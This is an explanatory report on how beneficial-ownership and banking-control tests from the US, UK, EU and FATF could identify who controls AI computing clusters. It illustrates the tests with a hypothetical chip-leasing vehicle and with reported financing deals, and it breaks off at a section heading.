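# Beneficial ownership tests for tracing who controls AI compute

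## What it means to own, run or use an AI computing cluster

AI compute means the specialised chips that companies use to train and run AI systems, together with the data centers that house those chips. A cluster is a group of AI chips networked so that they can work on one job. Large clusters cost billions of dollars, so companies often bring in outside investors to share the cost. Several companies can then each hold a stake in the same cluster, and the company listed as its owner may never run a job on it.

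Beneficial ownership tests are legal rules for identifying the person who ultimately owns or controls a company. They come mainly from laws against money laundering and anonymous companies, and banking law has related tests for deciding when one company controls another. Applying such tests to AI compute would require deciding who controls a cluster, a question with more than one sensible answer.

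In the simplest case one company owns the building, owns the computers and uses both. Pilz and Heim (2023), in *Compute at Scale*, put roughly 60% of data centers in this group. The other 40% were "colocation" sites, where a specialist firm provides the power, cooling and security for computers that belong to someone else. At either sort of site, the owner of the computers may use them itself or rent them out over the internet as cloud computing. (The figures cover data centers of all kinds, and only a small fraction of those house large AI clusters.)

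### A cluster and the parties to it

Suppose 50,000 AI chips sit in a large shed outside an American town. A landlord built the shed and owns it, along with the wiring and the cooling plant. The local utility supplies the power.

The chips belong to Chipco, a special-purpose vehicle, meaning a company created to hold one project or asset. Chipco has no staff. An investment fund provided a third of the price of the chips and holds all of Chipco's shares. A group of insurers lent the rest, with the chips as security.

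Chipco leases the chips for five years to an operator, the company that runs the cluster day to day. The operator rents the shed, employs the technicians and sells all the capacity to one cloud tenant, a big technology company that has promised its customers more computing than its own data centers can supply. The jobs that run on the chips belong to one of those customers, an AI developer.

All of these arrangements exist. Tenants typically supply their own computers, so the real estate firm JLL left computers out of its forecast that buildings would cost an average of $11.3 million per megawatt in 2026, according to *Who Owns What Inside an AI Data Center (And How to Tell)* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). *VCI Asset Holdings 2*, a summary from the investment firm Apollo, describes a deal very like Chipco's. A new vehicle buys $5.4 billion of chips straight from the manufacturer, with $3.5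 billion of debt and $1.9 billion of equity, and leases them for five years to SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which absorbed the AI developer xAI in February 2026. Reselling is also common. Microsoft rents some computing from smaller cloud companies and rents it out again to its own customers, according to *AI Chip Owners*, a public data set from the research group Epoch AI.

Each party in the shed can do something that the others cannot:

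| Party | What it holds | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord | The land, the building and the cooling | Evict the operator if it breaks the lease, or refuse to renew |
| Power supplier | The electricity connection | Cut the power if the bills go unpaid |
| Chipco | Title to the chips | Sell them, subject to the lease and the lenders' claim |
| Investment fund | Chipco's shares | Pick Chipco's managers and take the income left after the debt payments |
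| Lenders | A claim on the chips as security | Collect interest and, after a default, force a sale |
| Operator | The leases, the keys and the administrator passwords | Shut the chips off or lock a customer out |
| Cloud tenant | A contract for the whole capacity | Decide which customers get it, or end the contract on the agreed notice |
| AI developer | An account on the cluster, and the models it trains there | Choose the workloads, or take them elsewhere |

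These powers take effect at very different speeds. The operator could stop a training run the same day, although doing so might break its contract. The lenders have very little say over the chips until there is a missed payment. Some deals also protect lenders against losses after a default. One is a $35 billion financing from June 2026 for chips that a vehicle leases to the AI developer Anthropic. If Anthropic defaults and the chips sell for less than the debt, the chip company Broadcom pays the senior lenders the difference, according to the trade publication Capacity.

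### Four things that people call control

Buying a house illustrates the basic terms of ownership. Suppose Maria wants to buy a house without putting her name on the land register. She has a lawyer set up a company, Elm Street Ltd, and hold its shares on her behalf. The company then buys the house. Elm Street Ltd is the legal owner of the house because it holds formal title, and the lawyer is the legal owner of the shares. Maria is the beneficial owner, meaning the natural person who ultimately owns or controls an asset, whoever holds formal title. Statutes define the term more tightly, often with a percentage of shares. Look-through means tracing ownership from the register to the company, from the company to the lawyer, and from the lawyer to Maria.

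If Maria rents the house to a family for ten years and gives a caretaker a spare key, look-through still leads to her. That correctly identifies who gains when house prices rise, but not who held a loud party there on Saturday. A cluster is much more like the rented house than the empty one, and people ordinarily use "control" for at least four different things that a party may have in it.

**Title** is the legal right to an asset, which usually carries the power to sell it or pledge it for a loan. One cluster can have several titleholders, since the building and the chips can have different owners. Acquiring title can also take little of the owner's own money. In the Anthropic financing, an arm of Apollo put in $0.8 billion of equity and in effect became the owner of a vehicle with $35 billion of debt, according to 董's *标杆“芯片融资”交易*, a Chinese article that relays reporting by Bloomberg.

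**Economic benefit** means the income from the cluster and the risk of losing money on it. It tends to be spread widely. The law firm Pinsent Masons, writing about another chip-leasing vehicle, listed insurance companies, pension funds and credit investors among those whose money backs the debt. In that deal, the chipmaker Nvidia promised that the chips would keep at least 25% of their original value, so it still bears part of the loss if their price collapses, even though it has already sold them. A retired teacher whose pension fund bought some of this debt benefits from an AI cluster without controlling it.

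Spending on AI chips can be a misleading guide to who runs the clusters. Campbell's *Apollo Is Vastly Outspending the Neoclouds on AI Chips* (November 2026) reported that Apollo, an investment firm, had become a big player in AI chips. A ranking by money spent would therefore put Apollo above the neoclouds, the newer cloud companies that specialise in AI and whose whole business is running clusters.

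**Decision rights** are the powers to choose, under a contract or a company's rules, what happens to the cluster. They are easier to split among different parties than the other three. One company can hold the right to sell the chips, another the right to pick the customers, and a third the right to decide what the chips compute, as in the shed.

Shares and votes are a poor guide to who uses a cluster. At Hyperion, a data center campus that Meta is developing, funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl own 80% of the joint venture and Meta owns 20%, yet Meta manages the construction and the property, according to Bloomberg's *Meta, Blue Owl Confirm JV for Hyperion Data Center* (2025). Meta also leases every facility on the campus, for four years at first with options to extend, according to TelecomTV's *Meta Announces Joint Venture with Funds Managed by Blue Owl Capital*. The two sides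 committed $27 billion for buildings and long-lived power, cooling and network equipment, so the funds' 80% appears to be a share of those assets and is little guide to who controls the chips.

Such splits have an accounting purpose. Bird & Bird's *GPU-Based Financing in the Global Data Center Market* explains that the vehicle's debt stays off the AI company's balance sheet if the company neither controls the vehicle's management nor holds the decisive votes. The AI company instead commits to long-term use. It may therefore hold few votes for accounting reasons and still use the whole site for its own work.

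**Access** is the practical ability to reach the machines. It can be physical, as with a technician who can pull out a cable, or administrative, as with an engineer who can open and close customer accounts. A colocation firm has physical access but usually lacks the passwords. An AI developer that rents a cluster can start and stop its own jobs remotely and may never see the building. Access doesn't require a legal right. A hacker with a stolen administrator password has this form of control over a cluster and no other. Chipco could not log in, even though it has perfect title.

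Companies mix these meanings when they describe themselves. SpaceX wrote in its *S-1/A*, the prospectus for its 2026 share sale, that it owns and operates the training clusters Colossus and Colossus II. More than 200 pages later, it disclosed that an xAI subsidiary has three leases, worth about $20.2 billion in total, for computing equipment from Valor Equity Partners, a SpaceX director's firm.

The two statements may not conflict. The leased equipment may be only part of what SpaceX runs. Roytburg (2026) also reported, in *Elon Musk's best friend could make more than $100 billion*, that SpaceX's auditor decided the subsidiary had kept effective control of the chips it "sold" to Valor, which made Valor more like a lender than an owner. A reader who relied only on the word "own" would not have learned that Valor was involved.

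SpaceX also rents capacity at the Colossus sites to Anthropic, and that capacity may include some of Valor's chips. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that, under the terms Anthropic filed in October 2026, neither company can give notice until early 2027, after which either can leave on 90 days' notice. Anthropic's use of the rented chips is therefore firm for a few months, and then depends on both companies wanting to continue.

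### Why attribute compute to anyone?

Governments and researchers are interested in chips partly because they are easier to control than the other ingredients of AI. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argued that compute can be detected and measured, that its owners can exclude people from using it, and that very few companies make it. Data, algorithms and finished models are much easier to copy and share. But a government can only act on compute through a person or company, and which one depends on the government's aim.

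One purpose of tracing control is to see whether AI capability is concentrating in few hands. This matters because, according to *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), organizations that control the compute also control what gets built and evaluated. For this purpose, the party to identify is whoever chooses the workloads, which in the shed is the AI developer.

Epoch AI says it aims to describe which companies control the world's AI compute, but it counts rented capacity under the cloud company rather than the AI lab using it. Under this attribution rule, OpenAI and Anthropic appear to control little compute because they own very little of what they use.

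It is defensible to count the chips under either the developer or the cloud company. The developer decides what the chips are used for this year, but the cloud company will still have them when the contract ends and can then offer them to a rival or keep them for itself. Crediting the same chips to both and adding up the results would count them twice. Look-through matters here as well, because if one person controlled four of the ten operators on a list without disclosing it, the market would look more competitive than it was.

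Enforcing export controls requires different information. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips, especially to China, so an official reviewing a sale wants to know who is really buying. The official has to trace the buyer to its ultimate parent, the company at the top of the corporate group, and find out where that company is based. A method built to trace the owners of shell companies suits this task fairly well.

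An ownership test works less well after the chips are delivered. Chinese companies can also rent computing from clouds outside China, as Epoch AI points out, and renting doesn't change the chips' owner or the title records. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Yi, Nie and colleagues, 2025) sorted 775 data center projects outside the United States by the operator's nationality, because a government with legal authority over an operator has some control over chips that are already abroad. An official reviewing a sale looks at the buyer and its parents, but the operator and its customers matter more once the chips are in place.

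The remaining purpose is to know whom a safety rule binds. A rule might require whoever trains a very large model to first test it for dangerous abilities. Chipco has title to every chip involved, but binding it would be useless because it has no staff, no access and no idea what is running. The developer can do the testing because it has the model. The operator cannot easily judge the model, but it may be able to tell that a very large job is running, and it can stop the job. Sastry and colleagues explored, among other measures, having both cloud providers and AI developers report training compute, which would let a regulator compare the two accounts.

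Looking through the developer to its owners matters again if the developer is a thinly funded subsidiary that could go bankrupt rather than pay a fine. The regulator would then want to hold the parent responsible too, more for its money than for its knowledge of the model.

A change at the shed can matter for one of these purposes and not for another. If the investment fund sells Chipco to a foreign government, title and income go abroad, which an export official would want to know at once. But the same jobs run the next morning, and the safety rule binds the same developer as before. If the cloud tenant instead drops the developer and gives the capacity to a competitor, the deed, the shares, the loan and the passwords stay where they were. A register of owners would not change, although the use of 50,000 chips had moved from one company to another.

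## How company registers define a beneficial owner, and how well they work

Money launderers often hide property behind shell companies, which exist only on paper. Laws against this practice determine whose names a company must give to a register. Chipco has no staff, so it looks a little like a shell company, although few shell companies own assets as valuable as Chipco's.

The international standard comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering. Its Recommendation 24 covers companies and Recommendation 25 covers trusts. Such standards date from the early 2000s, and many countries still find them hard to apply, according to the IMF's *Unmasking Control*. The FATF toughened Recommendation 24 in March 2022. Countries must now make sure their authorities can get adequate, accurate and up-to-date information on who really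 owns a company, according to the FATF's *Guidance on Beneficial Ownership of Legal Persons* (2023).

### The test, step by step

The FATF test has an order:

1. Find every natural person with a controlling share of the ownership, held directly or through other companies. Many countries draw the line at about 25%.
2. If nobody holds that much, or if the people who do don't seem to be in charge, look for control by other means. This is power that comes from something besides shares, such as a contract, a right to appoint directors or a family tie.
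3. If that search also fails, record the senior manager who runs the company.

Suppose an investment fund holds all of Chipco's shares. A beneficial owner must be a natural person, so we look next at the fund's investors. If they are forty pension schemes and insurers, none with more than 5%, nobody has a controlling share. But the firm that manages the fund picks Chipco's managers, so if one of the firm's founders controls it, that founder is Chipco's beneficial owner through control by other means.

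If the management firm has thousands of shareholders and no dominant one, the search ends with a senior manager of Chipco. Chipco has no employees, so that manager might be an outside director who sits on dozens of similar boards for a fee. The register would then accurately list a real person who has almost no say over the 50,000 chips.

The test identifies whoever controls the company that owns the chips, so it does not require identifying the operator, the cloud tenant or the AI developer.

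A register is more useful if it records how each person qualifies as a beneficial owner, as well as their name. The FATF standard covers this too. According to the FSRC, the financial regulator of Saint Kitts and Nevis, a record should include the "means and mechanisms" of control, such as the percentage held and any nominee. A nominee is someone who holds shares or a directorship on another person's instructions.

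Trusts need a different method because nobody holds shares in a trust. One person hands over property, a trustee manages it and others benefit from it. The FATF's Recommendation 25 therefore identifies a trust's beneficial owners by role. They are the person who set up the trust, the trustees, the beneficiaries and anybody else with ultimate control. The FATF revised the recommendation in February 2023, according to its *Guidance on Beneficial Ownership and Transparency of Legal Arrangements* (2024). If a trust held a large stake in Chipco, the register could list several people with very unequal power.

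### American, British and European definitions

The United States, Britain and the European Union have each written the standard into law in their own words, and small differences can change who counts as a beneficial owner.

Under the US Corporate Transparency Act of 2021, a beneficial owner is any individual who either "exercises substantial control" over a company or owns or controls at least 25% of it, according to the regulation quoted in Dorsey's *FinCEN's Final Regulations to Implement CTA*. People in certain jobs, including president, chief executive and general counsel, automatically count as having substantial control, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Corporate Transparency* (2026).

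American law therefore counts a senior manager as a beneficial owner from the start, whereas the FATF test includes one only as a last resort. Almost every company has somebody to name, but a reader of the list still has to work out which people on it are owners and which are hired executives.

Britain's public register, run by Companies House, lists "people with significant control". Someone qualifies by holding more than 25% of the shares or votes, by having the right to appoint or remove most of the board, or by having significant influence or control in some other way. A company can enter its parent company instead of a person if the parent makes its own disclosures. The reader then looks up the parent to continue tracing who is in control.

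Regulation (EU) 2024/1624 will apply directly in every EU member state from 10 July 2027, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, sets the ownership threshold at 25% or more of the shares, votes or other ownership interest. Companies must also look for control by other means "independently of and in parallel to" the search for owners, even if they have already found a 30% shareholder.

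The regulation defines control as the ability to exercise significant influence and impose relevant decisions within the company. Certain powers always count, including the right to appoint most of the board, relevant vetoes attached to shares, and the power to decide how the company distributes its profits. Informal agreements, family relationships and nominees may also count, depending on the case.

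Although a lease is an agreement with the vehicle that owns the chips, it probably doesn't give the tenant control of the vehicle under this definition. The lease lets the tenant decide how to use the chips, but it doesn't usually let the tenant impose decisions on the vehicle's board.

An EU company that finds no beneficial owner must say so, justify that conclusion and list its senior managers separately. This is better than the older practice of entering a manager as the owner, since readers of Chipco's entry would not mistake its part-time director for its beneficial owner.

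The thresholds differ slightly too. Suppose four people each own exactly a quarter of a cloud company. All four are beneficial owners under the American and European wording, but none meets the British share test, which requires more than 25%. If five people held equal shares instead, none would qualify by ownership under any of the three tests.

The European Commission can lower the ownership threshold, normally to 15% or less, for kinds of company that carry a higher risk of money laundering. It has until July 2029 to assess which kinds carry that risk. A company set up to hold AI chips poses no obvious laundering risk, so the lower threshold might never apply to it, however important its chips were.

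| | United States (2022 rule) | United Kingdom | European Union (from July 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership line | At least 25% | More than 25% | 25% or more |
| Control without a large stake | "Substantial control", which senior officers have automatically | Power over board appointments, or other significant influence or control | Board appointments, vetoes, profit decisions, agreements, family ties, nominees |
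| If nobody qualifies | Rare, because senior officers count | The company states that it has no such person | The company explains why and lists its senior managers |
| Position in December 2026 | Only foreign companies report | Public register with identity checks | National registers still run under older EU law |

### Cloud companies, subsidiaries and joint ventures

The US Corporate Transparency Act exempted many companies from the beginning. Its 23 exemptions are mostly for businesses that already report to a regulator. One covers companies that file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission, as listed companies do. Another covers any "large operating company", which according to the GAO must have premises in the US, more than 20 full-time employees and yearly gross receipts above $5 million.

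Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle qualify under both. OpenAI and Anthropic far exceed the thresholds for a large operating company, and a neocloud with a few dozen technicians and one large contract would too.

The exemption also passes down to subsidiaries, so a subsidiary with no staff can be exempt because of its parent (Proskauer, *CTA*). But Orrick's *Do wholly owned subsidiaries have to file the beneficial ownership report* says the parent must own or control all of the subsidiary. FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that runs the American register, had confirmed this strict reading in January 2024 (Bettwy, Blaney and colleagues, *CTA*, 2024). FinCEN worried that a criminal could take a partial stake in a respectable company's subsidiary and hide behind the parent's exemption.

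Whether a company that holds a data center is exempt depends on who owns it. A subsidiary that Microsoft owns outright is exempt. The Hyperion joint venture between Meta and Blue Owl's funds probably would not have been, because the 2022 rule allows several exempt parents to share an exempt subsidiary but doesn't accept investment funds as parents for this purpose.

Chipco would probably have had to report for the same reason, although its lawyers might have argued that a regulated investment adviser runs the fund and so controls all of Chipco's shares, which could restore the exemption. If people owned part of a company only through an exempt fund, the company could report the fund's name instead of theirs, so Chipco's report might have named no individuals except those with substantial control.

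Listed companies disclose their large shareholders anyway, so the exemptions hid less about who owns the biggest cloud companies than about which subsidiaries those companies own. If a cloud company bought land for a data center through a subsidiary with an unrelated name, the subsidiary would have filed nothing with FinCEN linking it to the parent.

A British subsidiary would normally enter its listed parent in the public register. The EU regulation requires more when several companies stand between a company and its beneficial owner. The company must then describe the whole structure, including the name of each company in it and the size of its interest.

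The EU rules also apply to some foreign companies. According to the text on EUR-Lex, a company from outside the Union must name its owners in a national register if it buys real estate there, wins a public contract or becomes a customer of certain higher-risk firms. It must also do so if it buys a car for private use worth €250,000 or more from a dealer, or a boat or aircraft worth at least €7.5 million.

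Chips are not on the list, so a foreign company that installed €1 billion of them in somebody else's Finnish data center might not have to name its owners, though it would have to if it bought the data center.

### The American register since 2025

Before the Act, few American jurisdictions required companies to disclose their beneficial owners, according to the Federal Register's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirements* (2022). FinCEN's rule took effect in January 2024 and covered about 32.6 million companies. By December 2024, shortly before the deadline for existing companies, FinCEN had about 10 million reports, according to Randall's *FinCEN rule "essentially dead" for U.S. firms, compliance experts warn* (2026). Lawsuits then interrupted the rule several times.

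In March 2025 FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States from reporting its beneficial owners, and it excused foreign companies from naming their American owners. In August 2026 it made the change permanent and said it would delete the data it already held on American companies and people (Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz, *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*, 2026). FinCEN estimates that about 28,000 foreign companies still have to report. According to Randall, about 15 million reports are due for deletion by February 2027.

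The remaining register is close to useless for tracing compute because it covers only companies formed abroad that register to do business in an American state. A company formed in Delaware is exempt whoever owns it, and the GAO pointed out that a foreigner can generally form one by the same process as a resident. A foreign buyer could therefore hold chips in the United States through a Delaware company without reporting anything to FinCEN.

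The GAO examined the change in May 2026, while it was still provisional, and found that it exempted more than 99% of the companies that previously had to report. Treasury justified this on the grounds that reports from domestic companies would not be "highly useful" to national security and law enforcement agencies, but the GAO found no analysis in the rule supporting this.

US state records often don't identify a company's beneficial owners. Most states ask corporations for the names of directors or officers, who may own nothing. Only three states and the District of Columbia collect information on shareholders. Thirty states ask limited liability companies, the most common type of American company, for the names of members or managers. Delaware does not, although the agents who form companies there must take steps to check their customers' identities.

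New York passed its own disclosure law for limited liability companies, which took effect in January 2026. But the law borrowed the federal definition of a reporting company, so when FinCEN exempted domestic companies, New York's law was left covering almost no companies.

Attorneys general from 20 states and the District of Columbia sued in October 2026, according to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* (2026). They argue that an agency can't repeal an act of Congress by exempting nearly everyone the act covers. Treasury relies on a clause in the Act that lets it exempt a class of companies if their reports would neither serve the public interest nor be highly useful to investigators.

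The states also want the court to stop the deletion. The Act requires FinCEN to keep reports for at least five years after a company terminates, and the states argue that exempting a company doesn't terminate it. It is unclear whether FinCEN has already started deleting reports. If it has, a victory for the states might restore the duty to report but not the deleted reports.

A separate 2016 rule, set out in the eCFR's *Beneficial ownership requirements for legal entity customers*, still requires banks and some other financial firms to identify the beneficial owners of companies that open accounts. In February 2026 FinCEN let them stop repeating this check each time an existing customer opens another account.

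On 17 November, FinCEN proposed to write that relief into the rule, according to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026). The proposal also confirms that banks may ask about immigration status and permission to work where other risks justify it, and it would stop banks from accepting an individual taxpayer number in place of a Social Security number. It would not change who counts as a beneficial owner. Comments are due by 19 January 2027.

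So Chipco's bank probably knows who is behind it, even though the government's register does not show this. To get the information from the bank, an investigator has to find the right one and have grounds to ask. The GAO added that some transactions do not go through firms covered by the rule. Insurers and private funds, which supplied Chipco's money, are mostly not covered. FinCEN has also postponed new anti-money-laundering duties for investment advisers until 2028.

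### Public access in the EU and identity checks in Britain

In the EU, the main dispute has been over who may see the registers. A 2018 directive required member states to open them to the public. In November 2022, the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down that requirement in a pair of cases from Luxembourg. It held that public access seriously interfered with the rights to private life and the protection of personal data, and did so more than was strictly necessary.

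Several countries closed their registers to the public soon afterwards, though authorities kept their access. The court also accepted that journalists and civil society groups working against money laundering have a legitimate interest in the data, and a 2024 directive builds on that idea. A researcher studying who owns Europe's AI data centers could have a harder time getting access, because the research would concern market concentration rather than money laundering.

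Britain kept its register open, and its bigger problem has been accuracy. For years Companies House accepted most filings without checking who had made them. Since 18 November 2025, new directors have had to verify their identity before taking up the post. The requirement was extended to existing directors and people with significant control in stages over the following 12 months, according to Companies House (2025). More than a million people had already verified their identity voluntarily. PQ Magazine's *Identity verification rollout* (2025) reported an official estimate that six to seven million people would need to do so by mid-November 2026.

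It is now unlawful to act as a director without identity verification, and the company may also commit an offence, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Essential Corporate News* (2025). Companies House (2025) expected the checks to make fake and stolen identities harder to use and to show more clearly when one person holds many directorships.

These checks establish that a person is real, but not that the person runs the company, so a nominee with a genuine passport will pass. The checks also don't yet cover officers of corporate controllers, who will have to verify their identities only at a later date, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Companies House announces identity verification implementation date*. This gap matters for compute because the controller of a corporate vehicle is often another company.

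### How easy it is to form an anonymous company

A register depends on what companies report, and many companies are set up by firms that do this for a fee. International standards require these firms to identify the people behind the companies they sell. In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether the firms ask who their customers are. They sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 firms in 182 countries, asking for untraceable companies.

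According to the Global Anticorruption Blog's *Global Shell Games* (2014), researchers wrote to firms under 21 invented identities. Some of these customers seemed harmless, while others had profiles that should have made a firm suspect corruption or terrorist financing. In 48% of replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% it did not ask for any identity documents.

The team also varied the emails at random to see what changed the firms' behaviour. Findley, Nielson and Sharman reported in *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (2014) that an offer to pay a premium made firms less likely to follow the rules, and that a mention of international law had no significant effect. Signs of corruption led fewer firms to reply, but also lowered the compliance rate.

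Using data from 1,639 firms in 176 countries, Allred, Findley and colleagues found in *Anonymous shell companies* that firms in the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, complied less than those in developing countries or tax havens. A look-through that treats a Caribbean company as suspect and a Wyoming company as safe may therefore have the risks reversed.

The emails are limited evidence, because a firm that is casual in its first reply might still ask for a passport before it takes any money. The original round of emails also dates from 2011 and 2012, before Britain opened its register in 2016, so it is better evidence of why governments wanted registers than of how well registers work.

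Findley, Haberly and colleagues (2022) came closer to testing whether law changes behaviour. They drew on a second round of emails from 2020 and 2021, which took the total past 12,000, and compared the replies with data on how countries' rules on secrecy and customer checks had changed. This is a much better test than a single round of emails. But the data on rules stop in 2015, so the comparison is more about older duties to check customers than about today's registers.

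Criminal cases are even weaker evidence. The GAO described a man with links to the Sinaloa Cartel who laundered about $16.5 million in drug money using shell companies in Wyoming. The case shows that criminals use American shell companies, but a register might not have stopped him, since he could have named a stand-in as the owner.

### Cost and privacy

Critics of registers usually complain that honest businesses do the paperwork. In the U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the reporting duty burdensome for "millions of law-abiding business owners". FinCEN told the GAO that bank checks can help deal with the remaining risk. The GAO agreed that unnecessary burdens should be removed, but said bank checks don't record who owned a company when it was formed.

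In 2022 FinCEN estimated in the Federal Register that a company with a simple structure would spend about $85 on its first report. At that rate, 32.6 million companies would spend about $2.8 billion, before counting the higher costs for those with complicated structures. Opponents also objected to the steep penalties for failing to file, according to Thomson Reuters' *Domestic entities off the hook for beneficial ownership reporting under final rule* (2026).

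The cost argument against reporting is much weaker for AI compute. There are few large clusters, and a company that borrows billions of dollars to buy chips has presumably already paid lawyers to explain its ownership to the lenders. FinCEN estimated that reporting would cost a company with a complex structure about $2,600, a tiny fraction of the price of a large cluster.

A criminal can also easily lie on a form. But a false report is itself an offence, so prosecutors can bring that charge when the underlying crime is hard to prove. This works best against people the courts can reach, which would not include a foreign buyer who never enters the country.

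Privacy is the harder objection. In the *Joint Trades CTA Letter* (2026), American trade groups asked Treasury to purge the database immediately so that nobody could misuse or leak the data. The American register was never public, so they were worried about hackers and officials more than about the public. On the other side, the Oregon Department of Justice argued that the law behind the register helps police and prosecutors catch money launderers, fraudsters and tax cheats (Nguyen, *AG Rayfield Challenges Trump Administration’s Gift to Fraudsters and Tax Cheats*, 2026).

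A register can make some types of data public and keep others private. Britain, for example, publishes the names of people with significant control but not their home addresses. Much of the information useful for tracing control of compute isn't personal, such as the corporate parent of a data center vehicle and the size of each partner's stake.

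## How banking law decides who controls a company

Company registers are meant to identify the people who control a company, and most start with anyone who holds about a quarter of the shares. US banking law also has a 25% threshold, but the regulator is looking for controlling companies. A company with only 5% of the votes in a second company can qualify, depending on its other ties to the second company, such as board seats, shared executives and business between the two. A cloud company may earn most of its income from one AI developer that owns few of its shares, and a banking regulator would take that income into account.

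The main statute is the Bank Holding Company Act of 1956. It puts any company that controls a bank under the supervision of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The company must then accept examinations, meet capital requirements and stay out of many other lines of business. According to the Federal Reserve's *Control and Divestiture Proceedings* (2020), Congress wanted companies that control banks to have the money and skill to run them safely, and it wanted to keep commercial companies from controlling banks.

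### Three routes to control

The original Act had two tests, one for share votes and one for the election of directors. An investor could stay just below both and still get a bank's managers to follow its wishes. In 1970 Congress dealt with this by adding controlling influence, a standard under which a company can control another with a minority of its votes. Any one of three conditions is now enough, according to the copy of the statute published by the Federal Reserve:

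1. The company owns, controls or has the power to vote 25% or more of any class of the other company's voting shares.
2. It controls the election of a majority of the other company's directors, in any manner.
3. The Federal Reserve determines, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing, that it exercises a controlling influence over the other company's management or policies.

Because the 25% test applies to "any class" of voting shares, a company with 30% of a small class meets it even if that class carries few of the total votes.

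An investor can have a controlling influence without getting its way every time. In 1997 a federal appeals court held that "the mere potential for manipulation of a bank" was enough. But the term "controlling influence" gave investors little idea of what counted, and for decades the Federal Reserve decided case by case. Quarles (2019), then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in *Opening Statement on Proposal to Revise the Board’s Control Rules* that many of the doctrines were unwritten or little known.

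The Federal Reserve put most of its practice into a public rule in January 2020. The rule took effect that September, according to Troutman Pepper's *Federal Reserve's Revised Control Framework Now Effective and New FAQs Issued*.

### The 2020 rule, tier by tier

The rule consists mainly of presumptions. If certain facts are true, the Federal Reserve assumes that one company controls another unless the first company shows otherwise. The larger an investor's share of the votes, the fewer other ties it can have before the presumption applies.

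The figures below come from the Code of Federal Regulations' *Rebuttable presumptions of control of a company* (2021). The "target" is the company that the investor might control. Any one entry in a row is enough to create a presumption of control, and limits from lower tiers also apply to higher tiers.

| Investor's share of votes | Directors | Shared executives | Contractual restrictions | Business with the target |
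|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | No tiered limit | No tiered limit | No tiered limit | No tiered limit |
| 5% to under 10% | 25% or more of the board, or directors who can make or block major decisions | Two or more senior managers, or the chief executive | Any right that significantly restricts major decisions | 10% or more of the target's yearly revenue or expenses |
| 10% to under 15% | Also more than 25% of a committee that can bind the target, or a contested attempt to reach 25% of the board | As above | As above | 5% or more, or any business that is not on market terms |
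| 15% to under 25% | Also the chair of the board | One or more senior managers | As above | 2% or more |
| 25% or more | Control under the statute | Control under the statute | Control under the statute | Control under the statute |

**Under 5%**, the statute presumes no control. An investor with 4.9% could buy everything the target sells without meeting any of the tiered presumptions. Cleary Gottlieb's *Federal Reserve's Final Rule on Control* pointed out that the rule gives investors in this range much more freedom than they had before.

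**From a 5% stake**, an investor's contractual rights can create a presumption of control. The rule lists many restrictions that would normally do so, such as the right to stop the target from entering a new line of business, replacing its senior managers, merging or making a large investment. Rights to receive financial reports or to be consulted from time to time usually don't create a presumption.

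Banks asked for an exception for the standard restrictions in loan agreements, but the Federal Reserve refused because it reasoned that a veto gives the same influence whether it appears in a loan agreement or elsewhere. A lender with 6% of the votes would therefore be presumed to control the borrower if it imposed such restrictions, while a lender with no shares can impose them freely.

The Federal Reserve presumes that an investor does not control a company if the investor holds less than 10% of each class of its voting shares and triggers none of the presumptions of control.

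**From 10%**, the limit on business falls to 5% of revenue or expenses. Unusually generous terms are also enough by themselves, because a company that can obtain them probably has influence already. Committee seats count at this level only if the committee can act without the full board's approval, which excludes purely advisory committees.

An investor with a stake of 15% or more can do very little business with the target company before it is presumed to control it. If the target has revenue of $1 billion, trade of $20 million a year between the two companies is enough to create that presumption. The presumption also applies if even one of the investor's employees helps to set major policy at the target.

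**At 25%**, the other ties no longer matter, because the shares alone settle the question.

Investors can't avoid a tier by holding rights to shares instead of the shares themselves. Suppose a cloud company has 100 million shares, each with one vote. An AI developer owns 3 million of them and also has warrants for 6 million more, which are rights to buy new shares at a set price. The Federal Reserve treats the warrants as if the developer had already used them, so the developer has 9 million of 106 million shares, or about 8.5%, which is above the 5% line.

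Once a company reaches 5% of a target's shares, the Federal Reserve normally adds to its stake any shares in the target held by its directors, senior managers, controlling shareholders and their immediate families. If a developer held 8% of a cloud company and the developer's founder personally held another 8%, the developer would be treated as holding 16% and would face the limits that apply from 15%.

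### Presumptions that need no votes

A management agreement can create a presumption of control at any level of ownership if it lets one company direct or significantly influence another's general management, overall operations or core business decisions. Typical examples are agreements under which a general partner runs a partnership or a managing member runs a limited liability company.

The operator leases chips from Chipco, which has no staff, and uses them in its own business, so the lease alone probably doesn't make the operator Chipco's manager. This presumption would very likely apply if the operator also had a contract to run Chipco itself, choosing what Chipco bought and when it borrowed.

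Banking law also presumes that one company controls another if it consolidates the other's accounts with its own under US accounting rules, which have their own test of control. The Federal Reserve argued that relying on existing accounts would save companies work. Critics replied that the accounting rules had a different purpose and that someone other than the Federal Reserve could change them. The presumption is also harder to apply to compute because companies often design chip and data center vehicles to stay off their balance sheets.

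An investor with a third or more of a company's total equity is also presumed to control it, even if most of the investor's shares carry no votes. The Federal Reserve reasons that managers pay attention to anyone who could unsettle the company by selling a very large stake.

A company that used to control another must hold a smaller stake than a new investor to avoid being treated as in control. The Federal Reserve presumes that a company is still in control if it had 25% of the votes or a majority of the board within the past two years and keeps at least 15% of the votes. Under this test, a technology company that spun off its data centers and kept 18% would normally be presumed to still control them, unless an unrelated party held at least half of every class of votes.

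### How a company contests the presumption

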